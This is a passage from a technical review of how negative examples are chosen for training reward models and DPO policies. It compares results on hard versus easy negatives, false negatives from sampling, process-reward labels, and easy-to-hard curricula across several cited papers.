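Suppose 5% of a model's responses are at least as good as the demonstration. The chance that N samples include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^N. A perfect scorer would rank such a response first whenever the samples include one, so this is also the share of hardest negatives that are false negatives. The last two columns show this share when a verifier first removes the responses it judges correct but misjudges a few correct ones as wrong.

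| Samples | No check | Check that misses 2% of good responses | Check that misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 16 | 56% | 1.6% | 8% |
| 64 | 96% | 6% | 27% |

Without a verifier to check the responses, more sampling makes the hardest negative worse as training data, until nearly all the labels are wrong. A verifier prevents most of this damage. But choosing the hardest response from a large sample also tends to pick out responses the verifier has misjudged, such as a right answer marked wrong because the verifier can't read its format.

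The figures without a check are close to a worst case. Real scorers make errors, so they would miss some of the good responses, though they would also miss some of the hardest wrong ones. Good responses also cluster on easy prompts, which limits the share of false negatives. If 10% of responses are good on half of the prompts and no responses are good on the other half, the share is 41% at N = 16 and levels off at 50% as N grows.

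Once answers are checked for correctness, easy prompts cause the opposite problem. A model that is right 95% of the time gets all 16 attempts right on 44% of prompts, which leaves no wrong answer to use as a negative. The developer then has to skip those prompts, sample more, or edit a right answer to make it wrong, much as Fanconi and colleagues did with expert solutions.

One remedy for open-ended tasks, which have no such check, is to skip the highest-ranked responses when choosing negatives. If each of 64 samples has a 5% chance of being good, about three are good on average. If a perfect scorer ranks them and the top ten are discarded, the eleventh is good for fewer than one in 1,000 prompts.

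Researchers who train models to rank documents for search have the same problem, though their results are only loosely analogous. *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025) warns that overly difficult negatives are very likely to be false negatives, and it mixes random and hard negatives in equal numbers. In *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025), one selection method worked best when it discarded the ten top-ranked candidates. The paper also uses GPT-4o to compare candidates with the known answer and remove likely false negatives.

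A correct response can still be a valid negative if it is worse than the positive. *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)* (2025), which builds preference data for models that handle images and text, uses the highest-scoring correct response as the positive and all the other responses, correct or incorrect, as negatives. This keeps differences in clarity and logic that checking only the answer would discard, but it depends on a scorer that can rank correct responses reliably.

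### Best against worst in a reward model

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on open-ended tasks in *West-of-N*. They trained explicit reward models, though without demonstrations. They first trained a base preference model on half of the human comparisons in a dataset. They then sampled 64 responses to each of the remaining prompts and used the base model to pick the best as the positive and the worst as the negative. They trained the final reward model on equal numbers of these pairs and human comparisons.

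The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. The last column shows how often the summary that each reward scored highest out of 64 beat a single summary from the fine-tuned model. A separate preference model judged these comparisons.

| Pairs added to the human comparisons | Agreement with people | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples, ranked by the base model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
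| Best sample against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best sample against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The last two rows use the same kind of positive and differ only in the negative. The easier negative gave better results on both measures. Pace and colleagues attribute this to cleaner labels. Their base model agreed with people on only 72.5% of the held-out comparisons, so it often misjudged two similar summaries but seldom confused the best of 64 with the worst. GPT-4 agreed with more of the labels as N rose to 64, and removing the pairs that the base model was least sure about improved the reward further.

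They also prove that if the base model's estimate of the probability that one response is better is never off by more than ε, the best-against-worst label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. When ε is 0.1, this lower bound is 80%. The condition is hard to meet because the estimate must be this accurate for every possible pair, including pairs with the odd responses that a search through many samples tends to find. The proof also assumes that some pairs of responses have an almost certain true order.

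The advantage of using the worst sample as the negative would probably be smaller with demonstrations. The positive comes from an expert rather than a fallible scorer, so even a random negative is less likely to be better than the positive. The human comparisons may also have helped by supplying close pairs, which the best-against-worst pairs lack. Pace and colleagues didn't test a middling negative or the hardest one.

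### When the worst response is too bad

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained policies with DPO on chat prompts. They scored the policy's own responses with a public reward model and paired the best with the worst. Taking more samples helped only up to a point. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. This is indirect evidence about rewards, since the experiment trained policies.

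To find out why, they chose responses by position in each prompt's score distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ. They compared seven positions, from the lowest score to the highest, and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table shows a later run with 400 samples per prompt, in which the highest-scoring response was always the positive. Before training, the model's win rate was 23.8%.

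| Negative | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a negative at μ − 2σ, but the evidence for that exact position is weak. The three win rates from μ − 2σ to μ are within one percentage point of each other, and the benchmark has only 805 prompts. The data support avoiding both extremes more clearly than choosing any one position in between. Negatives close to the top did by far the worst. Training on them also left the loss high, which suggests that the policy couldn't distinguish the two responses.

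It is harder to explain why the lowest-scoring response makes a poor negative. Xiao and colleagues argue that a very wide gap saturates the loss, so the policy learns little from each pair and may overfit to outliers. But the worst of 400 samples from a normal distribution is on average only about 3σ below the mean, so the gap isn't much wider than with a negative at μ − 2σ. The lowest-scoring responses may instead have a different kind of flaw, such as being cut off or garbled. A policy could learn to avoid such responses without learning anything about ordinary mistakes. Xiao and colleagues didn't examine this possibility, though pairs of the best and worst responses did produce the lowest training loss.

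They recommend using the worst of five random samples as the negative. They describe this as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, though on a normal distribution the worst of five is on average only 1.2σ below the mean, which is still within the range that worked. With negatives chosen this way, taking the positive from a larger sample usually improved the policy, up to 200 samples. A developer whose positives are demonstrations wouldn't need the larger sample, so five responses per prompt may be enough.

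Using the worst of roughly 60 samples as the negative example helped the reward model of Pace and colleagues, but it was already too extreme for the policy that Xiao and colleagues trained with DPO. The results may differ because one group trained a reward model and the other used DPO, or because Pace and colleagues mixed their pairs with comparisons from an existing dataset. Neither group tested these explanations separately. The type of prompt is a less likely cause, because the method of Pace and colleagues also improved rewards for chat answers, including on UltraFeedback, the source of Xiao and colleagues' prompts.

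### Near misses on questions with checkable answers

When a check can rule out false negatives, harder negatives look more attractive. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared three kinds of wrong answer to school science questions from the ARC benchmark. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then scored each option by

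score = log p_positive(answer|question) − log p_negative(answer|question).

This is the log ratio that a reward model would learn, calculated directly from two models as in Sun and van der Schaar's exact version of Init-SFT, so it is closer to evidence about a reward than about a policy. The untrained model answered 60.0% of the test questions correctly. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 66.3%, and adding a negative model trained on the wrong options from the same questions raised it to 81.2%.

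These near misses worked best, followed by wrong answers to other science questions, then by sentences from an unrelated test. Even the unrelated sentences brought accuracy to about 70%. Most of the improvement with near misses came early, with nearly 15 points added by going from 64 wrong answers to 128. Hamdan and Yuret take this as a sign that the negatives bring out knowledge the model already has.

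However, the test favors training on near misses because its wrong options are near misses too. A reward meant to reject rambling or irrelevant answers might benefit more from easier negatives. Hamdan and Yuret also report a rise from 83.2% to 96.3% on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the right ending for a passage. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so some of the gain may come from detecting which endings a model wrote. This is less of a concern for the ARC comparison of near misses with other wrong answers to science questions, because exam writers wrote both.

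Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, tested near misses on full mathematical solutions. They trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, rather than a reward, so this evidence is indirect. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote two correct solutions to each of 16,254 problems. The same model wrote the negatives, so differences between models couldn't reveal which solutions were negative. Their method adjusts the probability of each solution toward a target that depends on its reward, instead of comparing pairs. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer that the verifier can read, and 0 when the verifier can't find a final answer.

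The table shows the policy's average accuracy on four benchmarks with one negative added per problem. For the last two rows, people read the negatives and sorted them into near-correct solutions, which are mostly valid but have a local error, and clearly invalid ones, which have unsupported or incoherent reasoning.

| Negative added | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16% | – |
| Reward 0 | 43.19% | +0.03 |
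| Reward 0.1 | 44.80% | +1.64 |
| Clearly invalid | 42.64% | −0.52 |
| Near-correct | 45.18% | +2.02 |

A reward of 0.1 mainly reflects a solution's format, not how close it was to correct. In the negatives used for the main experiments, 40% of those with reward 0.1 were near-correct, compared with 32% of those with reward 0. If the effects in the last two rows simply averaged, we would expect gains of about 0.5 points from the reward-0.1 negatives and 0.3 from the reward-0 negatives. The actual gains were 1.64 and 0.03, so something besides closeness must explain most of the difference. Some reward-0 solutions may have been sound reasoning that reached the limit of 2,048 tokens before giving an answer, and lowering their probability would discourage good reasoning. Cheng and colleagues don't test this.

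The difference in results between near-correct and clearly invalid negatives is better evidence for using hard negatives. Each kind was tested in a single training run, but repeated runs of the main experiment differed by only a few hundredths of a point. Sorting so many solutions by hand takes a lot of work, though, and a program that checks final answers can't tell the two kinds apart. The number of negatives also mattered less than their type. Adding a second negative per problem, chosen without regard to type, lowered average accuracy by 0.45 points.

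*AceMath* (2024) reports that, for explicit reward models in mathematics, selecting training responses by reward score gave higher average accuracy over seven datasets than random sampling. This supports some kind of selection but doesn't separate the effect of choosing negatives from the effect of choosing positives.

### Wrong answers used to score single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use wrong final answers to label the steps for such a model. A step's label is

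[gain in log-probability of the right answer] − [average gain in log-probability of the wrong answers].

Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 40% and that of a wrong answer from 10% to 20%. Both log probabilities rise by 0.69, so the label is 0, because the step hasn't helped to tell the two answers apart. If the wrong answer's probability falls to 5% instead, the label is 1.39.

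Lee and colleagues sampled four wrong answers per problem from the model. When the model kept answering correctly, they edited its answers, for example by changing a sign. The table compares reward models trained on each part of the label. The second column gives the probability that a correct step scores above an incorrect one, and the third gives accuracy on a set of MATH problems when the reward was used to choose among eight solutions.

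| Label based on | Correct step scores higher | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 41.9% | 41.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 72.5% | 40.8% |
| Both | 76.5% | 50.4% |

Without the wrong answers, the reward ranked steps worse than chance. One wrong answer worked about as well as four, and slightly better on MATH, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a stronger signal from a single hard negative. But they sampled that answer without selecting it for difficulty. They also don't compare sampled answers with edited ones, and they used the edits for easy problems, so the kind of negative varies with the problem's difficulty. One of their prompts shows the model the right answer and asks for a plausible wrong one, so some sampled answers may not be mistakes the model would make on its own.

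*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that editing may also leave signs that a reward model can learn to detect, that random steps from other problems are often too easy, and that model-written negatives need filtering. It instead uses a later step from the same solution as the negative for the current position. That step is written in the same style and may be valid in itself, but it comes too early. This method increased the training set from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without further human labels. Some of these negatives may be false too, because a later step can sometimes be a legitimate shortcut.

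## Training on easy pairs before hard ones

The recipes for picking hard negatives use one level of difficulty throughout training. A developer could instead start with easy pairs and move on to harder ones, which researchers call a curriculum. Zeng and colleagues' rounds roughly followed a curriculum, because each new policy wrote better negatives than the one before. Most experiments on the order of pairs use DPO to train policies, so they are indirect evidence about rewards. Two papers cover explicit reward models, but neither uses demonstrations.

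### Measuring difficulty

Judging a pair's difficulty by the known strength of the models that wrote it takes no extra computation. If GPT-4 wrote the positive and a much older model wrote the negative, the pair counts as easy. But this method gives every pair from the same two models the same difficulty, even though the quality gap varies widely from pair to pair.

A judge can measure how hard a pair is by scoring both answers, with a smaller difference meaning a harder pair. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) checked this measure on pairs of Reddit summaries for which people had recorded how sure they were of their preference. A 70-billion-parameter reward model tended to score the two summaries further apart when people were surer. A language model that labeled the same pairs made more mistakes when people were less sure. Pairs that are hard by this measure therefore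 tend to be mislabeled more often.

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe an earlier method, Curri-DPO, in which a judge ranks four answers to each prompt. The best answer is always the positive, and the negative is first the worst answer, then the third best, then the second best. A developer could copy this design, using the demonstration as the positive. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that an "easy" pair for one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair for another.

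The third measure is the model's own loss or margin. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models with DPO on one half of a dataset and computed the loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the losses for each pair. A pair with a high average loss counts as hard. The average had correlations above 0.92 with the number of training steps a model needed before it could reliably rank the pair.

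With demonstrations, this third measure can make two equally good answers in different styles look like an easy pair, because the loss is low whenever the model can tell the positive from the negative, including by a source cue. A false negative, on the other hand, looks like a hard pair.

### What the order can change

Reordering the pairs doesn't change which reward fits all of them best. But most of these experiments make only one pass over the data, so the last pairs may have more influence than the first.

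In the first worked example, the order of training could change whether the reward favors style or correctness. With negatives from the weak generator, the style marker was worth 5.9 units of reward and correctness 1.8. With the fine-tuned generator, they were worth 0.75 and 0.81. If a developer shuffles equal numbers of both kinds of negative, the marker is worth 3.0 and correctness 1.35, so style is still worth more. If training instead ends with a long run of negatives from the fine-tuned generator, the reward approaches the values for that generator, and correctness is worth slightly more. In the reverse order, the reward ends up close to the weak generator's values.

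Starting with the easy pairs could still be useful, because a preference for correctness shows up in far fewer of them. But in this example, the benefit comes from the pairs at the end of training and does not depend on a gradual rise in difficulty.

### GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT in different orders

Xu and colleagues ran an early test in 2023, measuring difficulty by the strength of the models that wrote the answers. They used DPO to train a LLaMA-7B model that had already learned to imitate ChatGPT. At first, every pair had a GPT-4 positive and an InstructGPT negative. The share of harder pairs then rose steadily to 100% over one pass through the data, about 100 steps. In one schedule, the harder pairs used ChatGPT's answer in place of the GPT-4 positive, and in the other they used it in place of the InstructGPT negative. They also ran both schedules in reverse, and every run used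 the same number of pairs and steps.

The table compares each policy with the LLaMA-7B model that imitated ChatGPT. GPT-4 scored each answer to the 218 WizardLM prompts separately, and each figure is the policy's total score as a percentage of that model's total.

| Positive | Negative | AlpacaEval win rate | WizardLM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | InstructGPT | 70.4% | 120.4% |
| GPT-4, then ChatGPT | InstructGPT | 72.5% | 126.7% |
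| ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | InstructGPT | 68.8% | 127.0% |
| GPT-4 | InstructGPT, then ChatGPT | 67.3% | 128.7% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT, then InstructGPT | 70.1% | 124.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that starting with easy pairs improves DPO, but their results give this mixed support. Their best AlpacaEval result came from changing the positive, which a developer with fixed demonstrations can't do. Moving to harder negatives gave the highest WizardLM score in their table but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.1 points compared with fixed pairs. The AlpacaEval differences are also small relative to the standard error of about 1.6 points on each figure.

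All four changing schedules beat the fixed pairs on WizardLM, whether easy or hard pairs came first, so the variety of pairs may have mattered more than the order. A second comparison, in which Xu and colleagues compared the policies with a model that imitated GPT-4, was more favorable to the curriculum, since only the two easy-first schedules beat the fixed pairs on WizardLM.

The order had a larger effect on plain imitation. A model trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers and then GPT-4's won 57.0% on AlpacaEval, while one trained in the reverse order won 47.5%. Xu and colleagues regard GPT-4's answers as harder to imitate, but those answers are also better, and a model trained only on them did better than either of the others. The simplest explanation is that the answers a model is trained on last influence it most.

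### A curriculum for an explicit reward model

Lin and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on a four-stage curriculum, using a quarter of the prompts in each stage. The base model wrote all the answers, some with instructions in the prompt to write a good or a bad answer (which they call "guided") and the rest without such instructions ("random").

| Stage | Positive | Negative | Source of the label |
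|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guided to be good | Guided to be bad | The instructions |
| 2 | Random | Guided to be bad | The instructions |
| 3 | Guided to be good | Random | The instructions |
| 4 | Better random answer | Worse random answer | A 70-billion-parameter judge |

The pairs in the second and third stages are called bridging pairs. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o judged the assumed negative better than the assumed positive in 4% to 9% of these pairs.

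The baselines used the same number of pairs but only one kind each. RLCD used guided pairs, and conventional RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) used random pairs with the judge's labels. Constitutional AI, an older version of RLAIF, also used random pairs, but the judge labeled them using randomly chosen written principles. The table shows results for the Llama model on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization, in that order. Reward accuracy is agreement with human preferences. Each policy was trained against one of the rewards with PPO, and GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with the base model's.

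| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 57% / 62% / 70% | 83% / 87% / 79% |
| RLCD | 65% / 77% / 78% | 85% / 88% / 81% |
| Conventional RLAIF | 71% / 76% / 82% | 88% / 90% / 85% |
| Curriculum | 77% / 81% / 89% | 93% / 95% / 92% |

With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the curriculum also gave the most accurate reward on all three tasks, 3 to 7 points above the best baseline.

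These comparisons change the pairs as well as their order. To isolate the order, Lin and colleagues rearranged the four stages without changing their contents. The Llama policy's win rates fell to 86%, 87% and 85% with the stages in random order and to 80%, 82% and 81% in reverse order. Every version had the same labels, so cleaner labels can't explain these drops. This is the strongest evidence that order matters for an explicit reward, although Lin and colleagues report only the policies' results for this test, not the rewards' accuracy.

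The stages differ in more than difficulty, however. The reversed curriculum ended with guided pairs, in which traces of the instructions could reveal the label, whereas the normal one ended with random pairs, which lack this cue and look more like what the policy will write. Ending on random pairs alone is apparently not enough, since a version that gradually replaced guided pairs with random ones, without bridging pairs, reached only 86%, 91% and 88%. Lin and colleagues didn't try shuffling all the individual pairs together, as developers normally do when training a reward model.

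Sorting only random pairs gave a smaller benefit. Ordering them by the reward model's own score differences gave win rates of 89%, 91% and 90% on the three tasks, compared with 88%, 90% and 85% for conventional RLAIF. Ordering them by a much larger reward model's scores gave 85%, 87% and 89%, which is worse than conventional RLAIF on the first two tasks.

### Whether to leave out the hardest pairs

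Gao and colleagues argue for leaving out the hardest pairs rather than training on them last. They trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters with DPO on two preference datasets. One set of runs used all the pairs in random order, another used all of them from easy to hard, and a third used only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order.

The models did better on the easy pairs, and performance dropped when the runs sorted from easy to hard reached the hard ones. Sorted and shuffled runs performed about equally over the easy pairs, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to removing hard pairs and little to the order. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. It raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

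They argue that this happens because some pairs involve distinctions that a small model lacks the capacity to learn. As evidence, they report that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

Another possible explanation is that the hard pairs are mislabeled. Gao and colleagues tested this by swapping the positive and negative in the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not help. But swapping every label helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, the swap would make 70% wrong. In a better test, they used a reward model to choose which labels to swap, and the win rate rose by less than one point. This suggests that wrong labels are not the main problem, unless the reward model also misjudges the mislabeled pairs. The result with larger models doesn't rule out wrong labels, because a larger model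 may be better at ranking correctly labeled pairs ahead of mislabeled ones, which would also let it use more of the data.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite, which is to keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They measured the margins with the implicit reward of an existing DPO-trained model, then trained explicit reward models on the selected pairs. Across four datasets, these models scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than models trained on a random 10%, and 0.1 to 2.8 points higher than models trained on 10% chosen by Gao and colleagues' method. Training on all the data still gave a higher overall score on three of the four datasets.

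This does not refute Gao and colleagues, who kept half the data and found that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument is also weak. They note that pairs with small margins have larger gradient weights, but those weights depend on the model being trained, and they measured margins with a different model. At the start of DPO, every pair has a margin of 0 and therefore the same weight. Still, their results are direct evidence that hard pairs can help an explicit reward model. Their method had a clearer advantage for DPO policies, beating training on all the data in seven of eight comparisons, so the type of reward doesn't explain the disagreement.

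### Training differently on hard pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, agree that hard pairs are bad for DPO but try to make use of them. They measured a pair's difficulty by the difference between the scores a language model gave its two answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B separately on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, the easiest pairs produced the best policy and the hardest produced the worst.

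The MixDPO method sorts the pairs from easy to hard and uses DPO until the score difference falls below 0.5. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it ignores the negative and trains the policy to imitate the positive. This avoids the problem Geng and colleagues saw, where DPO made both answers less likely. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
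|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. Selective DPO's gain over DPO disappeared once scores were adjusted for length, which suggests that the gain came mostly from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to produce them.

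In an ablation, Pang and colleagues stopped after training on the easy pairs instead of going on to imitate the positives from the hard ones. The imitation stage improved the length-adjusted win rate but not the unadjusted one, so its main effect may have been to shorten the answers. They did not try imitating the same number of positives from easy pairs, so it isn't clear that the positives needed to come from hard pairs. The amount of imitation also matters. When they raised the threshold to 1.5, so that imitation covered about half the data, the length-adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%.

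The choice of measure also made a large difference. Pang and colleagues found that the judge's score difference correlated with both a reward model's margin and the loss that Gao and colleagues used. But sorting the pairs by the reward model's margin gave MixDPO a length-adjusted win rate of only 7.1%.

Label noise could explain much of this. If a judge scores two answers almost equally, the choice of positive is nearly arbitrary, but DPO still learns from it. Imitation needs only a reasonably good positive, which demonstrations usually provide even when the negative is just as good, so a developer could fine-tune the policy on such pairs. This would not help train the reward, because imitation provides no comparison to learn from.

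### Changing only the order

Kumar and colleagues removed most of the label noise before testing the training order. They started with 92,840 pairs from two safety datasets and kept the 10,931 in which GPT-4o-mini rated the positive safe and the negative unsafe. They then used DPO to train three models of eight or nine billion parameters that had lost their original safety training. They counted a pair as easy if the model's own answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one.

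Kumar and colleagues tested a version that differed from ordinary DPO only in presenting the pairs from easy to hard. Averaged over the three models and three sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 23.5% to 19.3%. Both versions used the same cleaned pairs, so filtering and cleaner labels can't explain the drop. But for Qwen3-8B, the difference was within the variation between training runs. They didn't test the reverse order.

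The policies became safer, but the order had almost no effect on how well they ranked held-out pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Accuracy changed from 88.9% to 88.6% for the Llama model, from 86.1% to 86.3% for Qwen and from 83.6% to 84.1% for Yi. A developer who wants a more accurate reward may therefore gain little from the order alone.

Kumar and colleagues' full method cut harmful answers to 9.9%, but it also replaced DPO's reference model between stages. That step can't be applied to an explicit reward model trained with the pairwise loss, which has no reference model.
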